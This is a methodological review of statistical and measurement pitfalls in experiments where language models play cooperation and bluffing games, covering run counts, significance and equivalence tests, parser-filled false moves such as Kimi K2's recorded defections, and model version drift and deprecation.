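Lowering the temperature also makes repeated runs more alike, but Miller advises against it, partly because it can increase the variance between prompts. For example, if a model's probability of cooperating at temperature 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across prompts, switching to temperature 0 triples that variance, from 1/12 to 1/4.

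Some experiments don't need repeated runs. If the game has one round and the model answers with a single token, as when Akata and colleagues had models choose between F and J, the probability of the cooperative token is the cooperation rate under that prompt. Miller recommends using token probabilities where the provider reveals them. This doesn't work when a model reasons before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that run.

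### When every run is the same

Six of the twelve models Bin Tareaf tested showed no variation between runs to two decimal places. Over 30 runs at temperature 0.7, five of these six cooperated essentially every time and one essentially never. A confidence interval based on this variation has zero width.

A Wilson interval is better here too. If all 30 runs were fully cooperative, it gives a range of 89% to 100% for the probability that another run would be. But this applies only to the same prompt, because zero variation between runs suggests that σr is near zero and gives no information about σp. Qwen3-8B was one of the five models that always cooperated, and its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points when Bin Tareaf told it to reason step by step.

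### What a few runs cannot show

Very small samples can make a significant result impossible, whatever the models do. Bin Tareaf had six runs of each single-round game under the original prompt and two under each changed prompt. An exact rank test ranks all eight results and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two groups at least as much as observed. There are 28 ways to choose which two of the eight ranks belong to the changed prompt, all equally likely if the change has no effect. The most extreme arrangement has a probability of 1/28, and a two-sided test doubles this because the difference could go either way. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/28, or about 0.071, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

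| Comparison | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 runs with 6 runs | 28 | 0.071 |
| 3 runs with 3 runs | 20 | 0.100 |
| 3 runs with 6 runs | 84 | 0.024 |
| 4 runs with 4 runs | 70 | 0.029 |
| Correlation over 4 models | 24 | 0.083 |
| Correlation over 5 models | 120 | 0.017 |

Bin Tareaf therefore reports these comparisons as descriptive only. He may have been stricter than necessary, because each run contained 50 games. If nothing carried over from one game to the next, the games were independent under each prompt, and he could have compared 100 games with 300. The right unit of analysis depends on what the observations share, so it isn't always the run.

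The last two rows of the table apply to claims about correlations between abilities across models. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) reported a correlation of −0.95 between how well models judged a partner's confidence and how well they did in a bluffing game. After Pechon-Elkins and Chun excluded invalid data, four models remained and the correlation was −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85. Four scores can be matched with four models in 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation couldn't have a two-sided p-value below 2/24, or 0.083. They withdrew the claim because their data could neither support nor refute it.

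### How many games does a ranking need?

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also calculated how many games it takes to tell two models apart. They rated models on the Elo scale, where a model with a 50-point lead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57.2%, of its games against the weaker model. That is 7.2 percentage points more than if the two were equally strong.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed win rate over n independent games differs from the true win rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). For ε = 0.072, 356 games are therefore enough to bring the observed win rate within 7.2 percentage points of the true one with at least 95% probability.

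Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, so it requires more games than a method designed for win rates. With a normal approximation, about 185 games are enough for a margin of error of 7.2 percentage points. However, a researcher who runs 185 games would still miss a true 50-point Elo lead about half the time, because the observed win rate is as likely to fall below 57.2% as above it. Detecting the lead 80% of the time takes about 380 games, so the 356 games required by Hoeffding's inequality are a reasonable target.

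In one study, each pair of models played only 10 to 18 games of each type. With 18 games, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the observed win rate is within 32 percentage points of the true one at 95% confidence. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore make no claims about individual pairs and combine the results of all pairings into Elo ratings. These ratings still had a median standard deviation of 40 points, so a 50-point gap between two typical models could easily be due to chance.

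If a model's cooperation rate has standard deviation s between runs, detecting a difference of d between two models or prompts 80% of the time takes about 15.7 × s²/d² runs of each. With 30 runs of each, a researcher can usually detect a difference of about 4 percentage points when s is 5 points, as for Qwen3-32B in Bin Tareaf's data, but only about 22 points when s is 30, as for R1-Distill. Detecting a 10-point difference when s is 30 would take about 140 runs of each. The number of runs needed therefore depends on the model, and the only way to estimate s is to run a small pilot.

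Comparing two models on the same prompts can reduce the number of runs needed, because taking the difference for each prompt removes the prompt's general effect on cooperation. Miller recommends such paired comparisons. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference. The reduction is likely to be smaller in these games, since a prompt that changes one model's cooperation may not change another's.

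### Many comparisons

Researchers can easily test one more persona or setting on a language model, but each test adds another chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real effects, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Bin Tareaf made 182 comparisons between changed and original prompts. If no change had mattered, about nine would have looked significant by chance.

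Bin Tareaf used the Holm correction, which keeps the probability of any false positive at 5% or less. It ranks the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/k, the second with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. For p-values of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050. The second p-value exceeds its limit, so only the first is significant, even though the third is below its own limit. After correction, 64 of his 182 comparisons remained significant.

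Correcting for multiple tests also raises the minimum number of runs. Comparing four runs with four others can reach a p-value as low as 0.029, which is enough for one test. With two tests, the smaller p-value has to be at most 0.025, so four runs per group are too few.

A correction for multiple tests works only if it covers every test the researcher ran. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers state in advance which tests belong together, including those across prompts, settings and ways of reading the model's replies. Otherwise a researcher could try 20 prompts, publish the one that worked, and report a single uncorrected p-value.

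### A non-significant difference is not a match

A small experiment will often find no significant difference between two prompts even when the true difference is large, so that result alone is not enough to conclude that the wording doesn't matter.

To show that two rates are close, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible, for example 10 percentage points, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. (It is a 90% interval because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

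| 90% interval for the difference | Significant at 0.10? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −12 to +18 | No | No |
| −2 to +8 | No | Yes |
| +1 to +5 | Yes | Yes |
| +4 to +20 | Yes | No |

The experiment in the first row is too small to show whether the prompts produce different rates. If rates vary by 30 points between runs, showing that the prompts are equivalent within 10 points takes about 50 runs of each, even when the observed difference is exactly zero.

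Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests to compare models with people in a public goods game. In the first round, people contributed half their money on average, and eight of eleven models matched that to within 10 points. No model matched the human average in the last round. Finding no significant difference would have been much weaker evidence for the eight matches.

Equivalence tests have the same weakness as other interval methods when a model makes the same choice in every run. Qwen3-14B contributed half its money in the first round of every run, so its interval had zero width and passed automatically. That result doesn't show how much the model would contribute under another prompt. The test also treats the human average as exact, although it is an estimate from particular groups of people.

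### Are models a sample of anything?

Gao and colleagues compared 1,000 runs of each model in the 11–20 game with the play of 108 people. The people are a sample from a population, but the runs of each model aren't 1,000 individuals. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers to one prompt can be independent draws from a single model, but treating them as independent participants makes the sample seem larger than it is. The 1,000 runs show precisely how one model answers one prompt, but they provide only one example of how language models answer it.

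Messing argues that, for most purposes, researchers should treat prompts as a random sample but models as fixed, because they choose models deliberately and usually don't want to generalise to a population of models. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) adds that models aren't independent of one another. Developers train them on overlapping text, and train some, like R1-Distill, directly on another model's output.

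An average over models would mean little in Bin Tareaf's data. The cooperation rates of his twelve models average 78%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. If the models were a random sample, the 95% interval would extend about 23 points either way, past 100% at the upper end. Having seven Qwen models among the twelve doesn't necessarily reduce the number of independent observations, because even related models can differ completely. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated 7% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 100%. The average also depends heavily on the choice of models. Leaving out just the two that almost always defected would raise it from 78% to 93%.

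## Did the model make all the recorded moves?

Confidence intervals and significance tests take the recorded moves as given, even though the researchers' software may have supplied some of them. A model's reply doesn't always contain a usable move. The reply may be empty or cut off at the researchers' length limit. The model may also refuse to choose, or name an action that the rules forbid. A repeated game can't continue until both players have an action, so the software has to handle replies that don't contain a usable one.

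Suppose a model gets the same single-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times. It gives 80 readable answers, and 72 of those are cooperative.

| What the software does with the 20 failures | Cooperation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Drops them | 72 of 80, or 90% |
| Records defection | 72 of 100, or 72% |
| Records cooperation | 92 of 100, or 92% |
| Records a random action | about 82 of 100, or 82% |

The model's rate over all 100 games lies between 72% and 92%, whatever it would have done in the 20 missing cases. The range is as wide as the share of missing cases, so running more games won't narrow it.

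Dropping the failures gives the right cooperation rate only if the model would have cooperated as often in the missing cases as in the others. Repeating the question until the model gives a readable answer usually relies on the same assumption, and it also gives about 90% if each new attempt is like the first.

After a format error, the software in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of coordination games, prompts the model once more with a reminder about the format. If that also fails, it flags the round and excludes it from the statistics. It never guesses a move from words in the reply. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which used a prisoner's dilemma played on a network, the software allowed up to ten retries and then entered the fixed choice "GREEN". Whether this raises or lowers the cooperation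 rate depends on which action GREEN stands for. Format errors were most frequent in round one, so a default would distort the first-round rate most.

A refusal is harder to classify, since declining to choose may be the model's real response to the question. *Playing games with GPT* by Brookins and DeBacker (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. According to a review, *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), about 28% of GPT-3.5's replies gave no clear answer. If the 65% covers only the clear answers, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 47% of all replies. The model is therefore still more cooperative than people even if every unclear reply counts as a defection, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

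### The 1,498 defections that Kimi K2 didn't choose

The best-documented case of recorded moves that the model didn't make comes from researchers who corrected their own work. In February 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven models play 1,855 games of five types. They later checked their results against the raw transcripts and found that the model had given no reply for many of the recorded moves.

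The cause was a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. A reasoning model's hidden intermediate text counts towards such a limit, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, often reached it before writing an answer. The parser recorded the resulting empty reply as a defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves, 1,498 (78%) were empty replies recorded this way.

Kimi K2's recorded cooperation rate fell from 77% to 5% over the fifteen rounds, and the first version of the paper mistook the false defections for a strategy, crediting the model with "strategic defection timing". Based on the published counts, empty replies seem to have risen from between a quarter and a third of Kimi K2's moves in the first two rounds to more than 90% in the last five. The growing history of play may have given the model more to reason about, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun didn't test that.

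This table shows the effect on the average for all seven models.

| Rounds | Empty replies | Cooperation in non-empty replies | Cooperation as recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 5.1% | 94.5% | 89.7% |
| 3–4 | 9.9% | 95.4% | 85.9% |
| 5–6 | 12.6% | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| 7–8 | 14.5% | 93.0% | 79.5% |
| 9–10 | 14.9% | 89.4% | 76.1% |
| 11–15 | 15.1% | 89.5% | 76.0% |

Cooperation in the non-empty replies stayed between 89% and 95%, while the recorded rate fell to 76%. Because every empty reply was recorded as a defection, the recorded rate equals the cooperation rate among non-empty replies multiplied by the share of replies that weren't empty. If cooperation had stayed at 94.5% and only the empty replies had increased, the recorded rate would still have fallen to about 80%. Roughly 9 of the 14 points of decline therefore came from the token limit.

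The same limit produced different false moves in the other games. In a bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and sets a threshold, which is the lowest opposing claim they will challenge. The parser replaced empty replies with a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5 for 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's. Yet GPT-5-mini returned only 19 empty replies in the whole prisoner's dilemma experiment, so a model that answers reliably in one game may not do so in another.

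In a word game where two players try to say the same word, the parser recorded fragments of unfinished replies as moves. As a result, "word" became the second most common word that players supposedly agreed on. In an auction, when a model failed to answer, the software entered a default bid of half the player's private value, which is exactly the equilibrium bid. It entered this default for 88.8% of Kimi K2's replies, which made the model look like an excellent strategist.

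The defaults were easier to notice in the bluffing game than in the auction. The bluffing game forbids claims below the player's own number, but 25.9% of the recorded claims broke that rule, and nearly all of those were defaults. (The software didn't enforce the rule. DeepSeek V3 itself broke it in 3.2% of its moves, and the analysis counted those moves as honest claims.) The auction default was both legal and sensible, so it didn't stand out. It is safer to record a code for "no move" than any action that a player might plausibly choose.

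Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, returned no empty replies when it played the bluffing game. A researcher comparing the two models' recorded moves could easily have mistaken the newer model's ability to finish its answers for a change in strategy.

### What false moves do to the other players

In any round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects scores at least as much as its opponent. The false defections therefore helped Kimi K2 win, and the other six models lost to it every time. After Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the invalid data, those six models' ratings rose by 116 to 144 points.

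The rise makes the distortion look larger than it was. The corrected ratings average 1500 across the remaining models, so removing a very highly rated player raises everyone else's rating. The order of the six hardly changed. GPT-5-mini went from 8 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash to 8 points behind it, a difference well within the margin of error.

In the bluffing game, the false moves made Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini easy to beat. The other five models scored between 82% and 100% against them but only 35% to 66% against one another. These easy wins inflated the five models' ratings by anywhere from 43 to 176 points. Correcting the ratings moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62 points ahead.

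These distortions also help explain the withdrawn correlation between judging a partner's confidence and playing the bluffing game. For the four models with valid replies in both games, the correlation was −0.98 with their original ratings and −0.36 after Pechon-Elkins and Chun recalculated the ratings from valid games only. Adding the same number of points to every rating can't change a correlation, so the false moves must have shifted the four models' ratings by different amounts. A researcher who deletes the models that failed to answer therefore also has to remove their games from the other models' results.

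The corrected cooperation series of 0.89 to 0.95 leaves out the empty replies but keeps the moves that other models made after seeing a false defection. Kimi K2 took part in 7 of the 28 pairings. An opponent that retaliated did choose to defect, but in response to a defection that Kimi K2 hadn't chosen. Kimi K2 also saw these false defections in its own history. Some of the remaining decline, from about 0.95 to 0.89, may be an after-effect of the false defections.

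### The game in the paper and the game in the software

Parser defaults caused only some of the errors in the first version. Several findings failed because the paper described a different game from the one the models had played, or because the data were misread.

| Claim in the first version | What the correction found |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 timed its defections strategically | The parser had entered most of its defections |
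| Bluffing approached the equilibrium rate | The target was wrong, and the defaults had lowered the recorded rate |
| Models that judged partners well bluffed badly | Only four models had enough valid data, too few to tell |
| Results in the other games were unrelated to skill in the auction | The original figures couldn't be reproduced, and many bids were defaults |
| Rewording the bluffing game stopped models from bluffing | The analysis had reported missing data as zero |
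| Equal ratings in the word game showed that coordination was easy | Both players always received the same score, so the ratings couldn't differ |

The manuscript gave the wrong payoffs for the bluffing game. The prompts gave the right ones, but the researchers compared the models' moves with the solution to a different game, in which players with a low number (3 or less) should bluff 34.0% of the time.

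Under the real payoffs, a player gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for challenging an honest claim. If the probability of a bluff is p, a challenge earns an average of 4p − 2(1 − p) points, which is zero when p is 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun found, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest. Players with a low number therefore bluff two thirds of the time, and players overall bluff one third of the time.

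In the last two rounds, the model bluffed in 51.5% of its non-empty replies for low numbers. The recorded rate was only 34.4% because empty replies were recorded as the default claim of 1, which never counts as a bluff. The recorded rate seemed to confirm the original target of 34.0%, but two unrelated errors had produced the close match.

The prisoner's dilemma had a similar problem with the number of rounds. Every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, and the prompt gave only the number of the current round. According to the manuscript, however, each game lasted a random number of rounds between 7 and 15, and the players knew the maximum. Backward induction can start from a known maximum, so the first version compared the models' cooperation with a prediction of constant defection. That prediction doesn't apply because the models weren't told the maximum, and the corrected paper reports cooperation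 without an equilibrium benchmark.

The missing data came from the experiment that reworded the bluffing game. For the new wordings, the log lacked a field that the analysis code needed, so the code counted no moves and reported a bluffing rate of 0.000, although the models had often bluffed. These replies were the cleanest in the dataset, with none empty among 1,200 moves, so a check for failed replies would have found nothing wrong. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the error by comparing the analysis with the transcripts. A program that averages an empty set of observations should stop with an error or mark the result as missing.

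Unlike an error in the manuscript, an error in the prompt can affect how the models play. In one game, a player gives a clue and predicts how confident the other player will be. The players were told that an accurate prediction earned them each a point, but only the player who gave the clue received one. New analysis can't fully correct for this, because the models were responding to incentives that didn't exist.

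A scenario can also be labeled as the wrong game. When crowdworkers wrote everyday scenarios for *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), the researchers rejected 34 of the 80 meant to be prisoner's dilemmas because details of the game were incorrect. Many of the rejected scenarios described other games, such as chicken or a stag hunt.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0. The punishment and the sucker's payoff are equal, so a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting, and the game doesn't meet the strict definition of a prisoner's dilemma. The team took these values from the human experiment they were repeating, so the payoffs are sensible for comparing models with those participants.

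### Did the model understand the game?

A model can make a readable and legal move even if it misunderstood the rules or misread the history. Fontana and colleagues tested for this by asking models about the rules (such as the lowest payoff a player could get in one round), the history (such as what a player did in round five), and the current totals. They asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games against a random opponent, and the models answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time.

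The questions led to a better prompt. An earlier version made Llama 2 add up the points itself, which it did badly. Its answers became nearly perfect once the prompt included the totals. Correcting the prompt before the main experiment is better than discarding confused replies afterwards, because nobody has to decide which moves count.

Fontana and colleagues also checked whether Llama 2 could use the history, by having it play against a program that always defected. Defection is the only sensible response to such an opponent. With the full history in its prompt, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds, but then started cooperating again and cooperated fully after round 50. With only the last ten rounds in its prompt, it kept defecting, so they chose the ten-round version.

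Their choice is defensible, since a player who cooperates forever with a constant defector has probably lost track of the game. But it also means that they chose a setting by looking at the moves it produced. Another researcher who gave Llama 2 the full history could have reported a much more cooperative model. (The length of the history made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.)

Excluding replies from games where the model fails a comprehension check can also bias the cooperation rate. Suppose a model passes the check in 70 of 100 games and cooperates in 56 of them, but cooperates in only 9 of the 30 games where it fails. Its cooperation rate is 65% over all games and 80% after the exclusion. The 80% describes how the model plays when it understands the rules, which may be what the researcher wants to know. But it would be a misleading forecast of how the model will play in practice, where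 nobody removes the confused replies.

A token limit can bias the recorded moves toward cooperation even when the model fully understands the game. Step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-8B far less cooperative in experiments by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos and by Bin Tareaf. If models defect more often when they reason for longer, a token limit will remove more defections than cooperative moves. Kimi K2's 422 non-empty replies in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore be more cooperative than the 1,498 missing ones would have been.

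Pechon-Elkins and Chun can't recover the missing choices from their data. A researcher in their position could repeat the failed requests with a higher limit, or check whether cooperation falls with length among the replies the model finished. If it does, dropping the unfinished replies will make the model look more cooperative than it is.

### A validity record for each move

Pechon-Elkins and Chun now mark a move as valid if the recorded action matches the one in the raw reply, and invalid otherwise. Moves from empty replies are always invalid, and so are moves from unfinished replies where the software replaced the model's action with a default. A model stays in the ratings for a game only if at least half of its moves are valid.

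This test can accept a move that the model never settled on. Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies often stopped partway through its reasoning, and the software searched the unfinished text for an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, 77.4% of its moves passed the test, but a model may mention cooperation while still weighing its options, so a pass doesn't prove that it made a decision. Pechon-Elkins and Chun advise caution about this model's results. Their corrected cooperation series only requires a non-empty reply, so it also includes the 22.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's moves that failed the stricter test.

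A single valid-or-invalid label therefore leaves out information that a reader may need. A fuller record would contain the following for each move.

| Entry | What it lets a reader check |
| --- | --- |
| The exact prompt and the raw reply | Whether the model received the intended rules and gave an answer |
| Why the reply ended, and how many tokens it used | Whether the length limit cut it off |
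| The recorded action and where it came from | Whether the model stated it, the software found it in unfinished text, or the parser filled it in |
| The number of attempts and any reminder | Whether the move came from a changed prompt |
| Whether the rules allowed the action | How the analysis treated illegal moves |
| Whether all earlier moves in the game were valid | Whether the model was reacting to a false history |

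The last entry would have let Pechon-Elkins and Chun separate ordinary defections from retaliation against an empty reply. They have published the transcripts and validity marks for all 1,855 games, so other researchers can still separate the two, although the code for the corrections is not yet public.

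## Would the same model play the same way today?

Suppose a researcher repeats a published game experiment with the original code and model name, and the cooperation rate is 30 percentage points lower. If the original study had only a few runs, chance may explain the gap. Otherwise, something about the model has probably changed, and it can be hard to find out what because commercial models run on their providers' servers.

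At least five changes could be responsible, and using a dated snapshot reliably prevents only one of them. (In the table, weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training.)

| What changed | How it can alter the moves | Does a dated snapshot prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The version behind an alias | The provider points the name to a newer snapshot | Yes |
| Hidden settings | The provider changes its own instructions to the model, its filters or the default amount of reasoning | Not necessarily |
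| Availability | The provider withdraws the model, so the researcher has to use another | No |
| The host | Another company runs the same weights at lower precision | No |
| The order of the arithmetic | Identical requests get different answers, even at temperature 0 | No |

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Version drift is a change in a model's behaviour while its name or product line stays the same. It became a public controversy in the summer of 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

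GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the paper's first version tested only prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost an ability.

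The current version of the paper includes 500 composite numbers and still shows the decline. Both results can be right because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which excludes about 95% of the composites in that range. A model that checked a few small factors and otherwise guessed "prime" would do well on the paper's composites and badly on theirs.

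Most of the decline seems to have happened because the June version stopped reasoning before it answered. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. Without that request, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%. Reasoning first can also substantially change a model's cooperation rate, as it did with Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-8B.

Narayanan and Kapoor were also right that part of the study measured formatting. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's programs straight to an automatic judge, and the share it accepted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version added marks around the code that make it display neatly but stop it from running. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code from the same replies, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. In a game, a similar change in formatting could look like a fall in cooperation if the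 parser records unreadable replies as defections.

A model's answers can also drift a lot while its average score barely changes. GPT-3.5's score on a medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, a control that any repetition of a game experiment needs. On an opinion survey, 27% of the model's answers changed between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Drift is the difference between versions beyond the difference between two runs of the same version.

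### Aliases and hidden settings

Some model aliases are more ambiguous than others. OpenAI's retirement schedule lists two dated snapshots of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, so the name "GPT-4o" alone doesn't identify the version used in a paper. The schedule lists only one dated snapshot of GPT-4o mini.

An alias may also stop working when its snapshot does. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would still work after the August 2025 snapshot was shut down and, if so, what it would point to. The schedule gives both the same shutdown date. This is better for researchers than an alias that switches to another snapshot without an error, because they can tell from the failed code that something has changed.

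A provider can also keep the same weights but change the instructions it adds to each request or the filter that blocks some answers. Direct evidence of this is scarce because outsiders see only the replies. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and thought a stronger safety layer was the likely reason. But they compared two snapshots of the model, so new weights could also explain the drop.

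The amount of reasoning is easier to control, because providers often let the user set it. This setting matters more now that some differences between products have become settings. OpenAI used to sell GPT-5 pro as a separate model, and now recommends replacing it with GPT-6.1 Sol with the reasoning mode set to "pro". A paper that named only GPT-6.1 Sol would omit the reasoning mode, which the older model's name included. If a researcher relies on the default setting, the provider can change the experiment by changing the default.

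### When the model is gone

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's seven models, which played in February 2026, included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o mini is still available, but OpenAI has scheduled its shutdown for 14 January 2027. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists Gemini 2.0 Flash's shutdown date as 1 June 2026, the day the page was last updated. Google describes its dates as the earliest possible, and this one had already moved. A user in *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, had previously been told 31 March.

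Other models in these studies have similarly short lives.

| Model | Scheduled shutdown | Replacement the provider recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 9 March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 October 2026 at the earliest | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| GPT-5 mini | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| GPT-5 nano | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

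Google released the Gemini 3 Pro preview on 18 November 2025, so it was due to last less than four months, which is less time than many journals take to review a paper. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, but warns that previews may get as little as two weeks. The six months isn't certain, since OpenAI's schedule dates the notice for GPT-4o mini only three months before its shutdown.

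A researcher who switches to the recommended replacement is running a new experiment. In Affonso's study of 38 games, discussed below, the replacement in the first row cooperated about 20 percentage points less often than the model it replaced.

### The same weights on different machines

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can run the model, and they may run it differently. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 if the host rounds each weight to 4 bits. Rounding lowers the cost of running the model but slightly changes every score it computes. A 32-billion-weight model needs 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than a typical consumer graphics card holds, so the largest models in Bin Tareaf's audit presumably ran in a compressed form.

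Few studies seem to have measured how much rounding changes cooperation. It would be hard to tell from published results, because two 2026 studies of the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, found very different cooperation rates. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma and asked for the next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. When the other player had just cooperated, Llama cooperated in 99 of 100 choices. In Affonso's study, it did so only 14.3% of the time.

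The two studies used the same weights, but their experiments differed in too many ways to confidently attribute the difference in results to the host. Affonso reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies, and doesn't report the precision. But he also pooled several kinds of game and let the model explain its choice, while Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. In an example in Affonso's supplement, the letter for cooperation changes from one round to the next, which would make the history of play hard to follow.

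### Different answers at temperature zero

Identical requests sometimes get different answers even at temperature 0. At that setting the software always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores can vary slightly from one request to the next.

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

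A language model computes each score from a huge number of such sums. To save time, the graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and combines the results. The server also processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the processor splits the sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

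The difference is usually too small to matter. If the score for "cooperate" is a whole unit higher than the score for "defect", a tiny rounding error won't change the move, but it can if the two are almost tied. In one common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step can change which score is higher. At temperature 1, a shift of 0.125 in one score would move a 50% cooperation rate only to about 53%, but at temperature 0 it could turn a defection into cooperation.

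The error is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If, say, one token in 10,000 were close enough to flip, a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning would have a 39% chance of at least one changed token. Everything after that token may also change, though the final move often won't.

Pal and colleagues chose settings known to produce "relatively deterministic outputs", but the models still gave mixed answers in some situations. In 50 identical requests per situation, Llama cooperated 28 times after mutual defection, and GPT-5 cooperated 27 times after it had defected against a cooperator. Rounding may not be the only cause of these near-even splits, because relatively deterministic settings may still leave some randomness in the choice of tokens. Whatever the cause, the splits show that a single request at such settings can't replace repeated runs.

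### Successive models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of model generations, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 826,990 decisions. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, were meant to play each other, themselves and a set of fixed programs, with five repetitions of each match. The other nine, which were more expensive, played only the programs, once each. The cooperation rates below pool ten games, including prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and public goods games.

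| Product line | Successive models | Cooperation rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 53.7%, 23.0%, 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3, 3.1 | 56.2%, 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5, 4.6 | 69.0%, 70.9% |
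| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5, 4.6 | 70.4%, 71.5% |

Affonso summarises this as OpenAI's cooperation rate falling from 50.3% to 1.5% while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The OpenAI figures compare GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 nano, a smaller model. GPT-5 mini's rate was 6.3%, still a drop of 44 points from GPT-4o mini's. Affonso also warns that a company moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The defection rate would rise from 49.7% to 93.7%, less than double. The 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate by GPT-5 nano's.

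Neither company's trend holds for its larger models. OpenAI's rate rose by 25 points between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and Google's fell by about 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The Claude models hardly changed. Successive models can differ a great deal, but not in a consistent direction, so researchers cannot correct an old rate for the passage of time.

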